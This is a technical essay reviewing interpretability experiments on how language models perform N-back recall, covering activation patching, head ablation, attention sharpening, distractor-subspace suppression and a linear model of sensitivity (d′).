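Gong's models seem to complete the first stage in N-back but not the second, since probes separate matches from lures far better than the models' own answers do. This may be because the answer labels are arbitrary. The label "m" means "match" only because the prompt uses it that way, whereas "positive" already suits a film review. Repeating the task with answers such as "same" and "different" would show how much this matters. Arbitrary labels can't be the whole explanation, because the models align ordinary non-matches with "-" and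 reject nearly all of them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some evidence that the final weights can be used on early layers, even if alignment develops late. Its companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explains that an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one neuron in layer 28 adds "John" both when the text calls for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it calls for the John of the Gospels. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

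This makes it more reasonable to follow a single direction through many layers, but the direction that represents "John" in those layers may not be the readout vector for "John", since the last few layers could translate one into the other. Shone and Dunlap interpret the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which, unlike the logit lens, allows for such a translation. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token are almost at right angles in the first third of the model, and their cosine similarity rises to about 0.7 by 58% of the depth. A logit-lens score near zero in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that an item is absent. The finding about neurons also doesn't directly cover attention heads, which bring the distractors to the query.

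### Measuring target and distractor alignment separately

When the answer is an item, a researcher can score the target and each distractor at every layer and compare them with items that are not in the context. In the task where Alice moves from New York to Boston, the two measures would be

target alignment = score(Boston) − average score of absent cities

distractor alignment = score(New York) − average score of absent cities

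These should be raw scores from before the final softmax. Subtracting the scores of the absent cities removes any increase that applies to cities in general, which the animal lists show could be large. Swapping the cities' roles across trials removes any bias toward a particular city.

The two scores still overlap. In the worked example, some of the distractor's 1.9 comes from target content. If *a* and *b* are the amounts of target and distractor, and absent items score zero, then

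*a* + 0.2*b* = 2.3

0.2*a* + *b* = 1.9

which gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 1.5. Gurnee and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to find how much of each concept to swap. The amounts are useful for describing what the vector contains, and the lead of 0.4 for predicting the answer.

N-back needs a different method, because the letters are not possible answers. The score for "r" wouldn't help anyway, since the query is itself an "r" whether or not the target matches it. A better approach is to change one earlier letter at a time and measure the change in *w* · *h*, the model's preference for "m" over "-". The earlier 2-back sequence had an "r" at position 7. Four versions of it separate the effect of the target, at position 5, from that of the lure, at position 4:

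| Position 4 | Position 5 | Query at position 7 | Correct answer | Preference for "m" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | s | r | no match | *p*₀ |
| b | r | r | match | *p*₁ |
| r | s | r | no match | *p*₂ |
| r | r | r | match | *p*₃ |

The target's effect is the average of *p*₁ − *p*₀ and *p*₃ − *p*₂. The lure's effect is the average of *p*₂ − *p*₀ and *p*₃ − *p*₁. A model that does the task perfectly has a large target effect and a lure effect of zero. The correct answers to all the earlier letters are the same in the four versions, which matters because Gong's prompts include those answers. A researcher would average the effects over many sequences, with lures on both sides of the target.

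Gong's median acceptance rates give a rough idea of the two effects at the output. In 2-back, the models accept about 88% of matches, 79% of lures and 4% of other non-matches. Converting these rates to *z* values, as in the calculation of d′, puts matches 2.9 units and lures 2.6 units above other non-matches. A lure therefore shifts the typical model's decision value toward "match" almost 90% as much as a real match does. The later analysis of removing distractors uses a fuller model of this value.

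To measure the effects at earlier layers, a researcher has to replace *w* with a direction that accounts for the remaining layers. The standard J-lens is a bad choice because it averages the Jacobian over ordinary text, where "m" is just a letter. To get the direction that favours "m" as an answer in this task, the researcher would instead average over N-back prompts and include only the effect of the query's vector on its own output. If the target's effect then rose at earlier layers and the lure's reached the same size only later, that would favour the interference account. A lure effect that was just as large from the start would be easier to explain by a head that had read the wrong letter.

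## Which attention heads fetch the target, and what happens on errors

To find out whether a lure error comes from a head that read the wrong letter, a researcher first has to identify the relevant heads among the more than a thousand in a large model. The usual method is *activation patching*, which means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another and checking whether the answer changes.

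### Ranking heads by activation patching

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. The model first processes a "clean" prompt while the researcher saves its activations. It then processes a "corrupted" prompt that has a different correct answer. In the third run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the output saved from the clean run.

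Gong uses two N-back sequences that differ only in the letter N places before the query, so the query is a match in one and not in the other. He patches one head at a time and computes

recovered share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's average preference for "m" over "-" in that run. If the preference is +1 on the clean sequences, −1 on the corrupted ones and +0.2 with a head patched, that head recovers 1.2 / 2, or 60%. In 2-back, the top head alone recovered between 16% and 73%, depending on the model. The same head usually came first at every N.

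Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its input vectors instead of changing a word. Zhang and Nanda advise against this because noise can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the task. When they looked for the layers where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swapping words did.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying an activation from a clean run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If the answer depends on two heads working together, restoring either one alone may recover nothing. Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that always copied the letter three back would have the same output in both of Gong's 2-back sequences, so it would score zero however much it interfered. His ranking therefore finds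 heads that respond to the target but can miss those that bring in distractors.

### Where attention lands on missed matches

Gong measures how strongly the five top-ranked heads attend from the query letter to the target's line of the prompt and to the lines just before and after it. He counts the target as located if its line gets at least as much attention as each of those two lines, which would happen about a third of the time by chance. On matches that the models answered correctly, the heads located the target on a median of 88–91% of trials.

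He then looked at misses, the true matches that a model calls "no match". To study them, he also trained a classifier, using only trials that the model got right, to predict the answer from the same five heads' outputs. The classifier indicates whether their outputs on a miss resemble those that normally accompany "match" or "no match".

| What happened on misses (median across models) | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
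|---|---|---|---|
| Attention was elsewhere | 16% | 7% | 8% |
| Attention was on the target, but the heads' output was already wrong | 41% | 55% | 57% |
| Attention was on the target and the output was right, but later layers lost it | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The heads attend to the target about as often on errors as on correct answers, so misdirected attention can't explain most errors. The clearest evidence of failures after retrieval comes from the trials where later layers lost a correct output.

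The middle row is harder to interpret, and it becomes the largest group as N grows. Gong's criterion for locating the target is lenient. A head that gave 40% of its attention to the target and 30% to each neighbour would pass, although most of its output would come from the wrong lines, much as the precision account predicts. On the interference account, the head might instead have read the right line after earlier heads had written other letters into its vectors. The classifier will also have made some mistakes, especially because Gong trained it on correct trials and then applied it to errors.

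Similarly, *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that in models that take images, deeper layers attend more to the part of the image that contains the answer than to the rest, even when the model answers wrongly.

### Lure errors and searching by content

False alarms on lures show nearly the opposite pattern. On 91–96% of them, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target. Taken at face value, this matches the precision account's prediction. Lure errors are probably also more common than misses. At a 79% acceptance rate for lures next to the target, a typical model would make about three errors on the four lures in each 2-back sequence, but only about one miss if eight of the 24 letters were matches.

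Gong's explanation is that the heads attend to earlier occurrences of the query's letter rather than to the position N places back. A head that attended by position would locate the target whether or not it matched, but on correctly answered non-matches, these heads located it only about 25% of the time.

Two other papers make this distinction precise. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head *positional* if its attention stays on the same positions when the input tokens are rearranged, and *symbolic* if its attention moves with the tokens. In the 2-back sequence from earlier, the query at position 7 is "r", with an "r" at position 4 and an "s" at position 5. A positional head that attends two positions back attends to position 5, and a symbolic head that matches "r" attends to position 4. If the two earlier letters trade places, the trial becomes a match, and we can't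 distinguish the two kinds of head because both attend to position 5.

This weakens the claim that the models locate the target. On a missed match, a head with no information about N would still attend to the target, because the repeated letter is there. Gong's analysis of misses establishes only that the heads find the repeat. They may depend on other components to determine how far back it is, since *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) proves that symbolic heads cannot perform certain positional operations.

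The models seem to get that help, because probes on the query's vector nearly always distinguish a match from a lure. This makes content search a plausible explanation for the lure errors, but the attention data alone don't establish it. The most useful comparison would be with lures that the models correctly rejected. If the heads attend to those lures just as often, attending to a lure can't be the cause of the error. Gong's figure of 25% doesn't provide this comparison, because it combines rejected lures with all other correct non-matches.

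### Ablating the heads, and what changes in larger models

To check that the top-ranked heads matter, Gong *ablated* the top ten by replacing their outputs with their averages over other trials, which removes whatever the heads contribute about the current trial. Sensitivity fell in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.93. He left out two combinations with sensitivity close to zero. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers had a median effect of 0.00. The main exception was Pythia-70M, which lost more than 1 point of d′ from random ablation in both 2-back and 3-back. It has only 48 heads, so ten is about a fifth of the total.

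The medians hide large differences between models, both in the effect of ablation and in where the heads attend on misses.

| Model | Attention elsewhere on misses, N = 2 / N = 3 | d′ before ablation, N = 2 / N = 3 | Change in d′ from ablating the top ten heads, N = 2 / N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8% / 1% | 1.52 / 1.40 | −1.71 / −1.49 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19% / 8% | 1.93 / 1.26 | −1.02 / −0.34 |
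| GPT-2 Large | 72% / 54% | 2.24 / 1.43 | −1.16 / −0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17% / 4% | 2.18 / 1.75 | −0.76 / −0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% / 45% | 1.53 / 1.44 | −0.27 / −0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68% / 51% | 2.42 / 1.60 | −0.48 / −0.17 |

Gong excludes GPT-2 Large from the medians because its top heads attend to none of the three lines, although including it would barely change the medians. The model's top ten heads do matter, since ablating them removes more than half of its sensitivity. The mismatch may arise because Gong patches each head's output at every position but measures attention only from the query letter. A head that acted at an earlier token could rank highly without attending from the query to the target.

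Qwen2.5-14B is a bigger problem, because it is the largest model and the best at 2-back. Its attention was elsewhere on 68% of its 2-back misses, about the rate expected if each of the three lines were equally likely to get the most attention. The model may fail to find the target, or the five heads Gong measured may not be the ones that find it. The ablation results make the second explanation more likely, since the model kept 80% of its sensitivity in 2-back and 89% in 3-back without its top ten heads.

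Across the fifteen models, ablating ten heads does less damage as model size increases. Gong concludes that larger models spread the task over more heads. That may be true, but some of the trend would appear anyway, because ten heads are a smaller share of a larger model (about 0.5% of the 1,920 in Qwen2.5-14B). Ablating the same percentage of heads in each model would be a fairer comparison.

Models can also compensate for missing heads. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one layer of attention heads is disabled, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found incomplete compensation in models of many sizes. Heimersheim and Nanda say backup components replace about 70% of a lost contribution. If so, an ablation would reveal only about 30% of what a head normally does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent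 repair comes from components that were already opposing the head in the intact model. Either way, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that the heads do little.

So the attention results give no good evidence that Qwen2.5-14B finds the target on the trials it gets wrong. Gong acknowledges that the account based on particular heads may not extend beyond 14 billion parameters, but his results already give reason to doubt it at 14 billion. Size may not be the only cause, because Pythia-6.9B mostly attends to the target on misses, and with only one model above 7 billion parameters, we can't separate the effect of size from that of model family. For larger models, the interference account has to rely on the probes and the experiments that remove distractor content, which don't require identifying the right heads.

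### Sharpening attention

If the heads pass on a blurred copy of the target, concentrating their attention should improve performance. Gong tested this on the top three heads by dividing their attention scores by a *temperature*, where values below 1 sharpen attention and values above 1 flatten it. In the earlier softmax example, a temperature of 0.67 raises the top position's weight from 70.5% to 81%.

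| Temperature for the top three heads | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| 0.67 (sharper) | +0.05 |
| 0.8 (slightly sharper) | +0.03 |
| 2 (flatter, N = 2 and 3 only) | −0.32 |

The gains from sharpening are statistically significant but tiny, and no combination of model and N improved by more than 0.30. When Gong changed the temperature of every head at once, flatter attention worked best in 19 of 30 combinations and sharper attention in only two.

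Gong explains the small effect with a bound. If a head already gives 90% of its attention to the target's line, at most 10% goes to distractors, and sharpening the head can remove at most its own share of the interference. Sharpening doesn't remove the distractor content that other heads write.

This reasoning applies to matches, where the heads mostly attend to the target. On lure errors they attend to the wrong line, and sharpening would make that worse. Suppose a head's score for a line adds a content part and a position part. The lure's line gets 4 for content, because it contains the query's letter, and 1 for position, for a total of 5. The target's line gets 0 and 2, for a total of 2. A temperature of 0.67 increases the lure's lead from 3 to about 4.5, so the lure gets even more attention. The overall gain could therefore be small because harm on lures partly cancels an improvement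 on matches.

Sharpening tests only whether attention is too diffuse. To test whether it is aimed at the wrong place, a researcher could add a bonus to the target's attention score on lure trials so that the heads attend to the target instead. If the false alarms continued, misdirected attention in those heads could not be their cause.

### Retrieval in other tasks

N-back is unusual in requiring an exact distance. In most recall tasks, the question contains a word that helps identify the answer, and Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models use several kinds of information to retrieve it. In one example, they ran a model on two texts. The first is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.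 The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second run into the first, just before the layer where the answer appears. The model's new answer indicates what information the vector carried.

| Mechanism | Information in the copied vector | Answer it would produce in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The answer is in the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The answer goes with "Ann" | ale |
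| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The answer "pie" could also mean that the vector already held the answer itself. To rule this out, they changed Ann's item in the second text to "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. The model did not answer "cod" after the same intervention, but it did when they copied the vector one layer later, so the earlier vector must have held a pointer that the model had not yet followed.

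With 20 pairs or triples in the text, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups, but only about 20% of the time in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could predict the model's probabilities by giving each group *i* the score

score(*i*) = bell curve around the indicated position + lexical bonus + reflexive bonus

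where each bonus goes to a single group. The predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the real probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that used only an exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. The mix of mechanisms was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The bell curve illustrates the imprecision that the precision account describes, since neighbouring groups get some of the score meant for the right one. In these tasks, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms compensate for this imprecision. They would be much less useful in N-back, where only position distinguishes a lure from a match. But N-back targets are always near the end of the text, where the positional signal was sharp, so it is hard to say how much of the imprecision carries over.

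Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested a case closer to lures. Among random tokens, they hid five three-token episodes that shared a middle token, such as B-A-H, C-A-F and X-A-M. The prompt ended with "X A", so the model should predict "M". The four transformers, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, usually gave "M" the highest probability, but the last tokens of the other episodes also got small peaks. When the researchers disabled the strongest induction heads, which copy earlier tokens, the probabilities often became more evenly spread over the five episodes. The heads that retrieve an item therefore also help to keep competing items out, which makes it harder to treat retrieval and interference as separate stages.

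In a simpler test with one repeated token, disabling induction heads reduced recall more than disabling random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. The differences in probability were small, at most about 0.02 percentage points.

The strongest evidence that models can fail to find the target comes from much longer texts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked about it. They looked for heads whose most-attended token was in the hidden sentence and matched the token the model was producing. Only about 3–6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the sentence. When the models made up an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, and when the models gave an irrelevant passage, the heads had attended to the wrong section. Gong's finding that attention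 is usually on target when a model misses a match comes from lists of 24 letters, and it doesn't extend to recall from long documents.

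## Removing distractor content from the residual stream

If distractor content causes recall errors, weakening it should improve recall. Researchers can test this without first finding the heads that retrieve the target, which is a big advantage in larger models. Gong ran the test on all fifteen of his models by blurring the information in the residual stream about which letter each distractor was. Sensitivity rose in nearly every model, and far more than when he sharpened attention. This is good evidence that the distractors' letters cause many of the errors, but weaker evidence about how.

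### How the intervention works

Gong first runs a model on calibration sequences and saves the residual vectors at the letters. He averages the vectors for each letter and subtracts the mean of those averages, μ. The centred averages span the item-identity subspace, which has 19 dimensions rather than 20 because they sum to zero. The 19 columns of a matrix *U* form an orthonormal basis for this subspace.

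While the model processes a test sequence, he replaces each distractor's vector *h* (written as a row) with

*h* − α((*h* − μ)*U*)*U*ᵀ

The difference *h* − μ is the vector's offset from the average. Multiplying it by *U* gives its 19 coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by *U*ᵀ gives a vector with as many entries as *h*. α is the fraction of that vector to subtract.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, with letter identity along the first, and the average vector is (1, 1). A distractor at (5, 2) is 4 units from the average along the letter dimension. Half removal (α = 0.5) moves it to (3, 2), and full removal moves it to (1, 2). The second dimension, which might encode the letter's position, doesn't change. After full removal, every letter has a value of 1 on the first dimension, so that dimension no longer distinguishes them.

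Gong edits the input to the first layer and the output of every layer at the letter, the answer and the line break of every earlier line except the target's. The target changes with each query, so the model has to process the sequence again each time. He doesn't edit the query's vector, so the edits can affect it only through attention.

Half removal erases nearly all of a distractor's original letter content within a few layers, because the stream carries old content forward and each edit halves what remains. This assumes that the letters keep roughly the same directions from layer to layer. If a distractor starts with 8 units of letter content and no layer adds more, the edit at the input leaves 4 units, and the edits after the next three layers leave 2, 1 and 0.5. The model can still read the distractors' letters in the earliest layers, along with any letter content that a later layer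 has just written.

### Effects on sensitivity

Half removal raised d′ in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.60. These are the same combinations as in the head-ablation experiment, with N from 2 to 4. The median gain was still 0.44 at N = 4. The next table compares half removal with full removal and two controls.

| What Gong removed | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Half of each distractor's letter component | +0.60 |
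| All of each distractor's letter component | +0.46 |
| A random 19-dimensional subspace in place of the letter subspace | −0.03 |
| The target's letter component, leaving the distractors alone | −1.54 |

For comparison, sharpening the top three heads raised d′ by a median of 0.05 at most. But the gains from half removal vary a lot between models, and even between values of N in the same model.

| Model | N = 2: d′ before, change | N = 3: d′ before, change | N = 4: d′ before, change |
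|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1.52, +0.38 | 1.40, +0.05 | Excluded (d′ near zero) |
| Pythia-160M | 1.85, +1.25 | 1.92, +0.30 | 0.96, −0.22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.93, +0.94 | 1.26, +1.47 | 1.07, +1.13 |
| GPT-2 (124M) | 2.08, +0.05 | 1.28, +0.71 | 0.87, +0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.18, +0.89 | 1.75, +1.15 | 1.18, +0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.53, +0.41 | 1.44, +0.99 | 0.88, +0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.42, +0.46 | 1.60, +1.78 | 1.29, +0.76 |

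The results for Qwen2.5-14B matter most, because the evidence from attention heads is weakest there. Reducing distractor content raised its d′ from 2.42 to 2.88 in 2-back, from 1.60 to 3.38 in 3-back and from 1.29 to 2.05 in 4-back. Removing a random subspace changed it by −0.10, −0.05 and +0.18. With the intervention, the model does better at 3-back than at 2-back, as does the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The interference account does not explain this reversal.

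Larger models tended to gain more, but the trend was moderate and had many exceptions. The rank correlation between model size and median gain was 0.57 (p = 0.03). Qwen2.5-14B, for example, had a smaller median gain (0.76) than Pythia-6.9B (1.13), Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.89) and GPT-2 Medium (0.86), which has only about 355 million parameters.

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Over 2-back and 3-back, in the fourteen models for which Gong lists these rates, the median false-alarm rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09, while the hit rate rose from 0.81 to 0.83. Lures must account for most of the drop, because in 2-back the models initially accepted only about 4% of ordinary non-matches, too few to explain the fall in the false-alarm rate from about 0.20 to 0.07.

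The split between hits and false alarms depends partly on the threshold, which Gong resets for each intervention. In 2-back, for instance, the smallest GPT-2 model's false-alarm rate fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but its hit rate also fell, from 0.93 to 0.77, and its d′ rose by only 0.05. The model mostly just reported fewer matches. The gains in d′ are therefore better evidence than the fall in false alarms.

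The random-subspace control is not very demanding. The narrowest stream has 512 dimensions, so removing 19 random ones takes out on average 3.7% of any given content, and less in wider models. Finding that such a small change has no effect shows that the procedure itself is harmless, but not that the letter subspace is special. Ransome's experiment on grid representations had the same weakness. A better control would remove 19 dimensions along which the distractors' vectors vary just as much, but which encode something other than the letter.

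Removing the target's letter changes the computation more, because the removal uses the real letter subspace. The big loss shows that the models depend on this subspace to compare letters. The loss doesn't help decide between the precision and interference accounts, because under both a model needs the target's letter to recognise a match.

### Removing a single direction

Xiong and colleagues had already found that suppressing information about the stimuli improves performance, and took this as causal support for interference. Gong replicated their method, which removes a single direction at the answer positions instead of a whole subspace on the distractors' lines. He chose the settings on calibration sequences and got a median gain of 0.11 over 28 combinations of model and N. Choosing the settings on the test trials, which would normally inflate the result, raised the median gain only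 to 0.12.

A gain about a fifth as large is not surprising, because one direction can't capture all the differences between twenty letters, and removing it at the answer positions also removes any target content along it. But the smaller result has an advantage. If the direction is the same on every trial, removing it gives the model no information about which earlier item is the target, whereas the larger intervention does.

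The two studies' results differ on which models benefit most. According to Gong, Xiong and colleagues' gains were largest in the weakest models, while Gong's own gains grew with model size. Stronger models might spread distractor content over more directions, so that removing one direction helps less. Or Gong's intervention might help stronger models more because they are better at using the one letter it leaves clear. Running both interventions on the same models, with equal amounts of letter content removed, would help explain the difference.

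Removing one direction may also fail because the model can recover what it encoded. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found this with text that models had memorised in training. Their main example is Pythia-70M, which can recite standard software licences almost word for word. They trained a probe to distinguish memorised passages from paraphrases in the same style, and tested it on a passage left out of the probe's training. They then subtracted from its accuracy the accuracy that the same procedure reached on two sets of paraphrases the model had not memorised. The difference, which they call the gap, estimates how much the probe detects memorisation rather than differences in wording.

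The gap peaked at 0.643 after the fourth of the model's six layers. There, Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction *v* (scaled to length 1) from the stream:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The gap at that depth fell to 0.161, but it had partly recovered by the sixth layer. Averaged over all six layers, it fell only from 0.323 to 0.193. Later layers evidently recomputed part of the signal from the remaining directions, which is a good reason to edit every layer, as Gong does. In another experiment, Rupa and Andy trained a new probe after each removal and had to remove four directions before a probe did no better than chance. The letter information in N-back could be just as redundant.

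Meanwhile, the model kept reciting the text. The average log-probability of a memorised token fell by between 0.053 and 0.116, which is a drop in probability of about 5% to 11%, compared with about 2% for unrelated text. Rupa and Andy conclude that the direction a probe uses is separable from the directions that produce the recitation. The model may therefore not need a direction for recall even if a probe reads it well, so researchers who choose a direction this way still have to test its effect on the answers.

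The partial recovery weakens this conclusion. If later layers rebuilt some of the signal, the model could have used that to recite the text. Removing the direction at every layer would be a fairer test. In a separate experiment, Rupa and Andy trained the model to give memorised passages and their paraphrases the same value along the direction at all six layers. Recall then fell much further, by 3.25 in log-probability per token. But training also changed the model's weights, so this doesn't show that the direction itself was responsible.

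That experiment also showed why a probe's low accuracy doesn't prove that an intervention has removed information. After training, a new probe on the last layer classified every left-out passage wrongly. The information was still there, because reversing the probe's answers would have made them all correct. If it had been erased, the probe's accuracy would have been near 50%. The same applies to suppression in N-back, where an AUC of 0.1 for a distractor's letter would mean that the letter was still easy to read.

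### A simple model of the gain

Gong explains the effect of suppression with a linear model of the decision, which he calls Proposition 1. It treats the final vector at the query as a sum of three parts:

*h* = γ*ye* + (sum of *B*ⱼ*g*ⱼ over all distractors *j*) + *z*

The first part is the signal, where *y* is +1 for a match and −1 for a non-match, *e* is the direction that represents this difference, and γ is the signal's strength. In the second part, *g*ⱼ is the letter content of distractor *j*, and *B*ⱼ is a fixed matrix that represents everything the heads and layers do to carry that content to the query. The last part, *z*, is noise unrelated to the letters. As before, the model decides by comparing *w* · *h* with a threshold.

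Let *S* = 2γ(*w* · *e*). The signal then adds *S*/2 to the decision value on matches and subtracts *S*/2 on non-matches. Distractors add an average of *b*₊ on matches and *b*₋ on non-matches. The distance between the two averages is

(*S*/2 + *b*₊) − (−*S*/2 + *b*₋) = *S* + β

where β = *b*₊ − *b*₋. Lures occur on non-matches and push the decision toward "match", which makes *b*₋ larger than *b*₊ and β negative. The distractor content and the noise are independent, so their variances, σ*D*² and σ*z*², add up. Dividing the distance by the spread gives

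d′ = (*S* + β) / √(σ*D*² + σ*z*²)

Removing a share α of every distractor's content multiplies β by 1 − α and the distractor variance by (1 − α)²:

d′(α) = (*S* + (1 − α)β) / √((1 − α)²σ*D*² + σ*z*²)

For example, let the signal be 2, the lure bias −0.8, the distractor variance 1 and the noise variance 0.44. Without suppression, d′ is 1.2 / √1.44 = 1. The next table shows how d′ grows with suppression.

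| Share removed | Distance between averages | Total variance | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.4 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.69 | 1.93 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 0.50 | 2.54 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.44 | 3.02 |

Half removal almost doubles d′ because it halves the lure bias and also reduces the variance. Halving the bias alone would raise d′ to 1.33, and the lower variance alone would raise it to 1.44.

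The model also gives a reason to interpret the trend with size cautiously. If the noise variance were 2 instead of 0.44, all else equal, removing half the distractor content would raise d′ only from 0.69 to 1.07. A larger language model might therefore gain more from suppression because it has less noise from other sources, even if it suffers no more interference than a smaller one.

Proposition 1 can't explain why half removal works better than full removal, as Gong acknowledges. When β is zero or negative, d′ in its formula increases with α all the way to α = 1, so full removal should give the highest d′, which is 3.02 in the example. But Gong found a median gain of 0.60 for half removal and 0.46 for full removal.

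The missing element is presumably damage that suppression does to the signal. If full removal reduced the signal in the example from 2 to 1.2, and half removal left it unchanged, full removal would give a d′ of 1.81, slightly below the 1.93 from half removal. Removal could cause such damage if the model uses the distractors' letters to work out how far back the target is, or to recognise a lure and reject it. Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for "France" from middle layers, the model became more likely to give France as a wrong answer. Removing a component completely could also produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, raise the more general problem that when features are entangled, intervening on one can have unintended effects further on. Because Gong's edits compound, his half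 removal may avoid much of the damage by leaving letters readable in the earliest layers.

Two other simplifications affect what the proposition can explain. It gives all non-matches a single average and spread, but the models accept lures far more often than other non-matches, so the non-matches form two groups. It also assumes that the matrices *B*ⱼ are fixed. In a transformer, how much a head copies from a line depends on attention, which depends on the line's content, so suppressing a letter can change where the heads attend. Gong presents the proposition as a model of the readout and did not derive it from trained weights.

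### The hint in sparing the target

The experimenter has to know which item is the target to suppress only the distractors. Identifying the target is the hard part of N-back, and the intervention does it for the model. Gong notes that the intervention can therefore serve only as a causal test, but identifying the target for the model also affects what that test shows.

A model might follow the loose rule of accepting any recent repeat. If each earlier "r" adds 1 unit to its evidence for a recent "r", a match and a lure both score 1, and no threshold can separate them. Removing half of the distractor content lowers the lure's score to 0.5 and leaves the match at 1, so the model gets both right with a new threshold of 0.75. Its d′ improves greatly, but distractors can't have interfered with its use of a target, because it never identified one.

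Many of the models behave roughly this way in 2-back. The lure's content still causes the error, as a supporter of the interference account could point out, but the fault would lie in the rule the model applies. The finding would therefore not support the claim that the model locates the target and then misuses it.

Information about which item matters doesn't always help a model. In *Unable to Forget*, models improved little or not at all when they were told to ignore old values or when they correctly stated where the latest value was. The paper contrasts this with people, who can actively unbind outdated associations from working memory before storing new ones. Gong's intervention roughly imitates this unbinding from outside the model. However, the failure of instructions doesn't rule out that the hint in the vectors explains the gain, because editing a model's vectors changes its computation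 even if it would not have followed a written instruction.

A researcher could test for the loose rule in a 2-back task by suppressing every earlier letter except the one three back. A model with the loose rule would answer "match" whenever that letter equalled the query. A model that compared the query with the letter two back would usually answer "no match".

Another test would spare the target and the letters just before and after it, removing content from farther back without revealing which of the three was the target. If d′ still rose, the farther distractors must have been interfering. If it didn't, the original gain must have come from weakening the nearest letters, where the hint is most useful.

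### Why the precision account also predicts a gain

Gong and Zhang's precision account implies that lure errors occur because a head reads the lure's letter. If so, blurring that letter should prevent these errors in two ways. The head would copy a weaker version of the lure, which would resemble the query less. It would also attend less to the lure, because heads that search by content need the letter to find it.

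The earlier lure-trial example shows how large the second effect could be. The lure's line scored 4 for content and 1 for position, while the target's line scored 0 for content and 2 for position. Keys depend linearly on the residual vector (apart from rescaling), so halving the lure's letter component halves its content score.

| Letter content removed from the lure | Lure's score | Target's score | Lure's weight if only these two lines compete |
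|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Half | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| All | 1 | 2 | 27% |

Suppression can thus redirect attention toward the target, which sharpening can't do when the lure starts with the higher score. The large difference between the two interventions (+0.60 versus at most +0.05) doesn't by itself favour the interference account, because we would expect the same difference if the heads were attending to the wrong line.

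A researcher could separate these effects by recording the attention weights in an unmodified run and holding them fixed during suppression. If the gain disappeared, it must have come from redirected attention. If it persisted, the weaker letter content must have been enough to produce it, but that content could still include a lure that the retrieving heads had read by mistake. A stricter version would leave those heads untouched and suppress only the distractor content that all the other heads copy. A large gain in that version would be hard to explain on the precision account. In Qwen2.5-14B, researchers would first need a better way to identify the retrieving heads.

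### Evidence that does separate the accounts

The probe results are the most useful for separating the accounts, because they don't depend on identifying heads. Probes on the vector at the query identified most of the lures that the models accepted, including those in Qwen2.5-14B. The models had therefore computed whether the matching letter was at the target or the lure position, even if a particular head had attended to the lure. The vector shouldn't contain this information if lure errors occurred because a model couldn't distinguish adjacent positions. The result is stronger evidence against imprecise position coding than for interference, since a model with the loose rule could also contain the information.

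Attention to the wrong line can't easily explain the misses in which later layers lost a correct output, so these misses provide a different kind of evidence.

Suppression, however, seems to correct mainly false alarms. The median hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. If distractor content were overturning correct outputs on missed matches, removing it should have turned many of those misses into hits. False alarms fell a great deal, but on nearly all lure false alarms the top heads had attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target.

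It may have done so, because the new threshold could hide the improvement. The median rates imply a d′ of about 1.62 before suppression and 2.30 after it. If Gong had set the threshold to keep the false-alarm rate at 23%, a d′ of 2.30 would give a hit rate of about 94%. The same increase in sensitivity can therefore appear as 14 percentage points fewer false alarms or 13 points more hits.

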